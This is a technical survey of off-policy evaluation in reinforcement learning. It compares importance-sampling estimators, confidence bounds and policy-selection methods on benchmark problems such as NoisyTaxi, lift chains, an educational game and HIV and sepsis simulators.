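Guo and colleagues tested options on NoisyTaxi, a version of a standard problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The reward is −1 for each step, 20 for a successful drop-off, and −10 for an invalid pickup or drop-off. The policy receives only noisy readings of the taxi's row and column, each correct 85% of the time. The reading of the passenger's location is also noisy until the pickup.

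Their options lasted one, two or three steps. The old policy chose an option of optimal actions with probability 0.7 and one of random actions with probability 0.3. The new policy chose an option of random actions with probability 0.05. Per-decision importance sampling had about a tenth as much error with the longer options as with single actions, and three-step options did best.

A rough calculation shows why. If the weights depend only on which kind of option the policy picked, each choice multiplies the average squared weight by $0.95^2/0.7+0.05^2/0.3\approx1.30$. Over a 15-step trip, the average squared weight reaches about 50 with one-step options and less than 4 with three-step options.

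However, each option length involves a different pair of policies, because a policy that commits to three random actions at a time differs from one that decides at every step. Guo and colleagues note that the old policies all performed about equally well, as did the new ones, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

The next experiment used single-step policies, with the same random-choice rates of 0.3 and 0.05, and cut each trajectory at the pickup. The passenger starts at one of four places with equal probability, and both policies eventually reach the passenger. The taxi's location just after the pickup therefore has the same distribution under both policies, which is the condition for restarting the product of ratios. The cut reduced the error about tenfold compared with per-decision importance sampling on the whole trajectory.

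Brunskill and her coauthors tested INCRIS on the three-state problem with fifty weakly linked rounds, or 100 decisions per trajectory. They had in mind applications such as diabetes treatment, where each day is almost a separate problem but morning blood sugar depends on the night before. Over 128 trials, INCRIS had about a tenth of the error of ordinary, per-decision, weighted, and weighted per-decision importance sampling. At some sample sizes, it had a hundredth of the error of the two unweighted methods.

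The problem was built to suit INCRIS, since almost everything that affects a reward happens within the last two decisions. The experiment shows that dropping old ratios can help a great deal when rounds are nearly independent. But the comparison did not include an obvious alternative, a fixed rule that always keeps only the last two ratios, so we can't tell how much the covariance test improves on such a rule.

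### Objections and a re-test

The NeurIPS 2017 reviewers of Guo and colleagues' paper wanted more realistic experiments. One called the taxi options artificial and asked for more typical ones, such as driving to the passenger. Guo and colleagues report in a footnote to the published paper that such options gave very similar results. Another reviewer, who rated the paper a borderline accept, doubted that INCRIS would work in realistic settings. The reviewer thought that it would need a lot of computation when there were many long trajectories, and that with limited data its error estimates could lead it to keep the wrong number of ratios.

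INCRIS needs much more computation as trajectories get longer, because it scores every possible cut for every reward. That makes 5,150 scores for a trajectory of 100 decisions and about 500,000 for one of 1,000, and each score uses the whole log. When Bossens and Thomas re-tested INCRIS, they had to limit it to the ten most recent ratios.

They used four simulated problems. In the two "lift" problems, an agent starts in the middle of a line and moves left or right. Most positions are lifts, which carry it onward whatever it does. In the stochastic version, moves sometimes go the wrong way. In the third problem, the agent manages a shop's inventory over 100 steps, and in the fourth, it drives a taxi that keeps serving new passengers. The entries below are mean squared errors, scaled by the squared range of the returns in the inventory problem. Except in the deterministic lift, the first three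 methods use weighted importance sampling.

| Problem | INCRIS | Per-decision | State-based per-decision | Stationary, estimated ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic lift, 7 positions | 4.00 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 533 |
| Deterministic lift, 17 positions | 23.7 | 15.2 | 0.13 | 758 |
| Stochastic lift, 9 positions | 0.30 | 5.39 | 4.04 | 243 |
| Stochastic lift, 17 positions | 4.72 | 5.28 | 1.82 | 306 |
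| Inventory, 100 trajectories | 0.064 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Inventory, 1,000 trajectories | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Taxi, horizon 10 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 1.28 |
| Taxi, horizon 1,000 | 27,676 | 4,876 | 4,653 | 232 |

INCRIS did well in the small stochastic lifts and in the short taxi problem. Its advantage shrank in the larger stochastic lifts, which Bossens and Thomas attribute to the limit of ten ratios. In the inventory problem, it needed 1,000 trajectories to roughly match the per-decision estimator, which is consistent with the reviewer's concern about small logs.

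In the long taxi problem, ten ratios cover only 1% of the decisions, so anything the policy did earlier, such as heading toward the wrong corner, goes uncorrected. The square root of the error is about 42 at a horizon of 250 and 166 at 1,000. Both work out to 0.17 per step, which is consistent with a fixed bias in every reward. Stationary importance sampling was much more accurate, with a typical error of 15 at the longest horizon. It did worst in the lifts, which Bossens and Thomas attribute to the lack of a stable long-run distribution of states.

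The result on the deterministic lift has a different explanation, probably the missing division by $n$ in the printed scoring rule. Bossens and Thomas point out that the first action always determines the final reward, so dropping its ratio is a mistake. But with seven positions, the end is only three steps away, and the limit of ten ratios didn't prevent INCRIS from keeping all three.

The new policy always moves right, losing 1 on each of the first two steps and earning 3 on the last. The old policy moves at random. If INCRIS keeps only the latest ratio for the third reward, its estimate of that reward averages 1 instead of 3, so the squared bias is 4. The variance for one trajectory is 9. Keeping all three ratios removes the bias but raises the variance to 63. The rule as printed adds the squared bias to this variance, which gives 13 for one ratio and 63 for three. INCRIS therefore keeps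 one ratio, and the squared bias of 4 remains however many trajectories are logged. If the 

variance were divided by the number of trajectories, the scores for 1,000 trajectories would be about 4.01 and 0.06, and INCRIS would keep all three ratios.

The reported error is 4.00. For the next four sizes, the same calculation gives 6.25, 9, 12.25 and 16, and the reported errors are 6.20, 8.94, 12.55 and 16.19. The match strongly suggests that the re-test used the rule as printed, and so made INCRIS look worse than it should have in this problem. The published results don't show whether the same flaw affected the other three problems.

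INCRIS would still have been inaccurate at 17 positions with the rule corrected. Keeping all eight ratios for the final reward of 8 gives a variance of $8^2\times255/1{,}000\approx16$. Ordinary importance sampling had an error of only 0.30 because it weights the total reward, which is just 1 after seven rewards of −1 and the final reward of 8. INCRIS weights the final reward separately from the negative ones, so it loses this cancellation.

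The re-test is also relevant to the 2017 objection to blending with a model. Bossens and Thomas included the weighted doubly robust estimator, one of the two extremes that MAGIC mixes. In the stochastic lift with 17 positions, its error was 0.84, compared with 5.28 for the weighted per-decision estimator. In the taxi problem at a horizon of 1,000, its error was 11,982, more than twice that of the per-decision estimator. So a model helped where the environment was small and easy to learn, but increased the error in a long problem with 2,000 states.

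### Dropping states instead of time steps

State-based importance sampling applies the logic of the covariance test to states instead of time steps. The lifts are ideal states to drop because the action taken there makes no difference.

Bossens and Thomas compared two ways of finding such states. One applies the covariance test to sets of states, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially, so they considered only sets of one or two states. The other fits a model to the log and drops every state in which the predicted value is nearly the same for all actions.

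In the deterministic lift with 17 positions, the covariance test left the error of ordinary importance sampling at 0.30, while the model-based method cut it to 0.003. The covariance test removed at most two of the 12 lifts, which achieves little. The model-based method identified all 12, leaving a product of two ratios along the direct route. With 1,000 trajectories, the expected variance is $(2^2-1)/1{,}000=0.003$, which agrees with the measured error.

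The state-based results in the table all use the model-based method, so they depend on a model that predicts well enough to identify unimportant decisions. The method reduced the per-decision error by a factor of two to four in the inventory problem, but by only about 5% in the taxi problem at the longest horizon. Combining it with INCRIS sometimes increased the error, as in the stochastic lift with 17 positions, where it rose from 4.7 to 13.0.

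### A long control task

A more recent paper, *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with continuous movements and up to 1,000 steps per trajectory. The data were 25,000 logged steps from a policy that followed the evaluation policy 90% of the time and acted at random otherwise. Over ten repetitions, weighted per-decision importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator were much less accurate and less stable than two methods that learn values with neural networks.

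The setup put importance sampling at a particular disadvantage. Kuang and colleagues estimated the old policy's action probabilities from the data instead of using the known ones. The new policy always takes the same action in a given state, so they added a little artificial noise (a standard deviation of 0.01) to assign probabilities to its actions. Because this distribution is so narrow, even a small difference between the logged action and the new policy's choice makes a ratio close to zero. If the trajectories were full-length, the log would also contain only 25 of them. The result is evidence against long products of ratios, but it doesn't show how well methods designed to shorten or replace those products would have done, because Kuang and colleagues did not test INCRIS, options or stationary importance sampling.

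## Confidence bounds and the decision to deploy

Outside a simulator, nobody knows the new policy's true value, so nobody can measure an estimate's error before acting on it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore compute a lower bound on this value instead of a single estimate. The user chooses an error rate $\delta$, such as 5%, and the bound exceeds the true value with probability at most $\delta$. A cautious user deploys the new policy only if the bound is higher than the current policy's value.

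### Exact bounds and long horizons

Thomas and colleagues first rescale the total reward so that the worst possible trajectory earns 0 and the best earns 1. They then apply ordinary importance sampling, and a concentration inequality limits how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality, by which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V\ \ge\ \hat V_{\text{ordinary}}-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

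where $b$ is the largest weighted return (total reward times importance weight) that any trajectory could produce. The bound holds for any number of independent trajectories, whatever the distribution of their returns.

The rescaling also ensures that missing data does not inflate the new policy's estimated value on average. If the old policy never takes some action that the new one might, the log lacks the rewards that would follow. Those rewards cannot be negative after rescaling, so leaving them out makes the weighted average too low on average. Thomas and colleagues show that the lower bound stays valid in this case, although the estimate is biased.

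In the two-chain problem with ten decisions, $b$ is 1,024, and a 95% bound with a margin of 0.1 needs about 157 million trajectories. If those decisions were grouped into five two-step options, with the old policy picking between two options at random each time, $b$ would be 32 and about 153,000 trajectories would be enough. The number of trajectories required is proportional to $b^2$, so each additional binary choice quadruples it.

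One tighter inequality, by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, uses the sample variance and divides $b$ by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. In the ten-decision example, it would require roughly 920,000 trajectories, far fewer than Hoeffding's inequality, but the number would still grow exponentially, about doubling with each additional decision.

Thomas and colleagues improve the bound by clipping, which replaces every weighted return above a threshold $c$ with $c$. Clipping cannot raise the expected value, so a lower bound on the mean clipped return is also a lower bound on the policy's value. The margin then depends on $c$ instead of the largest possible weighted return, $b$. They choose $c$ using one twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data being clipped.

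They compared the inequalities on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The log contained 100,000 trajectories of 20 decisions each. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest one observed was only about 316, and the average was 0.191.

| Inequality | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
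| Maurer and Pontil | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the largest observed return instead of $b$) | 0.055 |
| Clipped version | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are useless because the value cannot be below 0. Clipping works well here because the rare, very large weights contribute little to the value. But in the two-chain problem, a single weighted return of 1,024 accounts for all of the value. Clipping at 100 would reduce the expected value from 1 to about 0.1, and no amount of data could be expected to raise the bound above that.

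Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on online advertising, using a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. Each trajectory had 20 decisions about which type of advertisement to show. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the 95% bound was 0.077, barely above the old policy's value. With 5 million it was 0.0803. They then simulated deploying the new policy, and another million trajectories raised the bound to about 0.081. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that much data within weeks, which few hospitals or schools could do.

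### Bias and guarantees

These bounds work well for policies that choose among unchanged options, because such policies shorten the product of ratios without causing bias. They work less well with the covariance test, because if an analyst drops ratios that matter, the inequality bounds the expected value of the shortened estimate, which differs from the policy's value.

In the three-state problem, for example, dropping both ratios for the second reward gives an average of 0 instead of −1.2. With 10,000 trajectories, Hoeffding's inequality would put the 95% lower bound at about −0.05, far above the true value. With more data, the bound would rise toward 0, even further from the true value.

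An analyst who knew that the bias was at most 0.1 could subtract 0.1 from the bound and keep the guarantee. But the covariance test's estimate of the bias is unreliable over long horizons, and the consistency of INCRIS does not limit the bias at a given sample size.

A year before the covariance test, Thomas and Brunskill argued that bias is often acceptable. They wrote that exact bounds "often require an impractical amount of data", so practitioners use approximate ones, such as bootstrap bounds, which do not require a strictly unbiased estimator. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) makes a similar case for robotics, where data are too scarce for exact bounds.

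However, a bootstrap bound can fail badly over long horizons because resampling a log cannot produce a trajectory that the log doesn't contain. Suppose that ten correct choices in the two-chain problem led to a loss of 1 instead of a gain, so that the new policy's value was −1. About 91% of logs with 100 trajectories contain no trajectory with all ten correct choices. On every resample of such a log, ordinary importance sampling gives 0. The supposed 95% lower bound is then also 0, so it is wrong about 91% of the time.

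Rescaling the returns so that the loss counts as 0 would correct this for ordinary importance sampling but not for weighted importance sampling, where adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the estimate.

Dividing the data into episodes can also undermine a guarantee. Treating each day of diabetes treatment as a separate trajectory keeps the horizon short, but Guo and colleagues warn that importance sampling is then not consistent and its estimates cannot be trusted for high-confidence evaluation, because the days are linked. A new policy might produce good readings all day but leave the patient worse off the next morning. A day-by-day analysis would miss that harm, since every logged morning followed a day under the old policy.

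Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, but days from the same patient are not independent. Guo and colleagues suggest treating a person's entire record as one trajectory, which makes the horizon very long. It also leaves only one sample when all the data come from a single patient, as in a diabetes example in Thomas and Brunskill's *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (2017).

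### Choosing between policies

Often the decision is which of several policies to use. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) call a selection method fair if it picks the best policy at least as often as any other, whatever the size of the log. (This is unrelated to fairness between groups of people.) They show that picking the policy with the highest importance-sampling estimate can be unfair, even though each estimate is unbiased. In a shorter version of the paper, they call selection "perhaps the more important of the two problems", the other being evaluation.

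In the two-chain problem with ten decisions and 100 trajectories, the new policy is better but scores zero about 91% of the time, and the old policy then ties with it at zero. If every trajectory except the one the new policy follows earned a reward of 0.1, the old policy would instead score 0.1 in those cases and rank higher, although its true value is only about 0.1 and the new policy's is 1. The old policy would score higher more than half the time until the log contained about 710 trajectories. With 50 decisions, that number would be about $8\times10^{14}$.

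Importance sampling can favor the worse of two policies even when both are equally far from the old one. In another example from Doroudi and colleagues, an agent moves along a chain of ten states for 200 steps. Going left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Going right earns nothing until the last state, where it earns 10 each time. The old policy picks at random. One candidate goes left 99% of the time and is worth about 198, while the other goes right 99% of the time and is worth about 1,730. With 1,000 trajectories, ordinary importance sampling gave the worse candidate the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time.

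The log contains enough information to choose correctly. It would include roughly 370 visits to the last state, plenty for a model to learn that going right there earns a reward of 10, but importance sampling cannot pool these single steps.

A third example is relevant to tutoring programs and dialogue systems, where users can leave at any time. Trajectories last either 2 or 80 steps, with equal probability. The policy that does well on short trajectories has a value of 1.39, and the one that does well on long trajectories has a value of 39.61. Their median estimates from ordinary importance sampling were 0.98 and 0.010, respectively, so the much better policy looked about a hundred times worse. A typical 80-step trajectory has a weight of around $10^{-56}$, so the long trajectories add almost nothing to the estimate. This could lead to choosing a tutoring program that drives students away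 early.

As a remedy, Doroudi and colleagues apply weighted importance sampling separately to trajectories of each length and then combine the results. When they combined the results according to how common each length was in the log, the method always selected the better policy in this example. If the policy affects how long people stay, the analyst must also estimate how common each length would be under the new policy. With their heuristic for this estimate, the method usually selected the better policy in a small test but still ranked the worse policy higher in one setting.

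They also give a condition that guarantees fairness. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the largest possible importance weights of the two policies, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ their largest possible total rewards, with a minimum of zero. Selection by ordinary importance sampling is fair if

$$w_1M_1+w_2M_2\ \le\ |V_1-V_2|\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}}.$$

In the modified two-chain problem, this requires about 450,000 trajectories, although about 710 are actually enough. The analyst also has to assume a value for the gap $|V_1-V_2|$, which is unknown. A related rule avoids that assumption by picking a policy only if its estimated lead exceeds a margin based on Hoeffding's inequality. It picks the worse policy with probability at most $\delta$, but over a long horizon it will usually pick neither.

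Comparing many candidates makes false approvals more likely. If 20 new policies are all slightly worse than the current one and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time if the errors are independent. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 restores the overall guarantee, but it doubles the number of trajectories that Hoeffding's inequality requires. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed an algorithm that searches for a better policy while keeping such a guarantee. The user sets a minimum performance, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below it is at most $\delta$. *SNPL* (2025) states that in digital experiments, where effects are small compared with the noise, splitting the data or correcting for multiple tests often leads to unstable choices or misses real improvements.

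### A trial with 2,000 players

Brunskill had used importance sampling to choose among policies for real students before any of this work on selection. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu, Brunskill and colleagues (2014) applied it to Refraction, a puzzle game that teaches fractions. The policy made six decisions per player about which concept to present next, and the reward was roughly the number of concepts the player completed. The logged data came from 11,300 players who had received concepts in random order.

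Mandel and colleagues used per-decision importance sampling to compare more than 20 ways of learning a policy. They divided the log into five consecutive periods and tested each policy on a period they had not used to train it. This guarded against policies that suited only one group of players, such as those at home during a school holiday.

They then ran four policies in the game, each with 500 players. The policy that had looked best offline adapted to each player's behavior. It earned 32% more reward than either random ordering or the order the game's designers had chosen, and both differences were statistically significant. The designers' order did slightly worse than random ordering both offline and in the game.

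The rewards observed in the game all fell within the 95% intervals computed offline. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the intervals are reliable. Mandel and colleagues measured each policy relative to the random one, which leaves three informative comparisons. Intervals that contained the observed reward only 80% of the time would pass all three about half the time. The intervals also assumed normally distributed errors and came from only five periods, so they were not exact guarantees.

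The short horizon made the evaluation possible. The game's rules allowed only 560 different sequences of concepts, so each sequence would have occurred about 20 times in the log on average if nobody had quit. Mandel and colleagues caution that evaluating a deterministic policy over a long horizon would take a very large amount of randomized data.

### Running the new policy briefly

A new policy may also use a treatment that did not exist when the log was made, in which case reweighting the old data cannot estimate the policy's value. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, including Brunskill, 2024) proposes running the new policy for a short time and predicting the rest. The method uses the old data to fit a regression that predicts a trajectory's total reward from its first $h$ steps, then applies the regression to the first $h$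 steps of new trajectories and averages the predictions.

For this to work, patients with the same first $h$ steps must have the same expected future reward under the old policy as under the new one. Nam and colleagues call this soft surrogacy. It is plausible if, for example, a new drug helps more patients recover in the first five days, and those who recover by then do equally well afterward under either treatment. The old data must also include early trajectories like those the new policy produces, and the reward must depend only on the patient's states.

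The assumption fails if the policies differ later. Two policies might pass through identical states until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other nothing, and a shorter trial could not distinguish them. Aggressive cancer treatment is a more realistic example, since patients may respond well at first and suffer harm later.

Nam and colleagues also developed a doubly robust version, which corrects the regression using the ratio of each early trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. It is unbiased if either the regression or the ratio is correct, but it still relies on soft surrogacy.

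They tested their estimators in simulators of HIV and sepsis treatment, where they thought the assumption probably did not hold exactly. Each test used 500 short trajectories from the new policy and several thousand full-length ones from the old policy. They report accurate predictions after 10% of the horizon (20 of 200 steps for HIV and 2 of 20 for sepsis).

The published errors are labeled "mean squared error" but appear to be absolute errors, since several simple methods have an error of about 404 in the HIV problem, where the true value is 404.87. If so, the sepsis estimates were off by 0.03 to 0.04, which is small compared with the gap of 0.17 between the two policies, but the HIV estimates were off by 51 to 67, almost as much as the gap of 68.

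Nam and colleagues also tested whether the predicted values differed from the old policy's results. In both simulators, at least some of their estimators gave p-values below $10^{-6}$ after 10% of the horizon. But the test treats 500 predictions as observed outcomes, so it doesn't account for regression errors or any failure of soft surrogacy. Even a very small p-value therefore doesn't give the kind of guarantee that an exact lower bound does.
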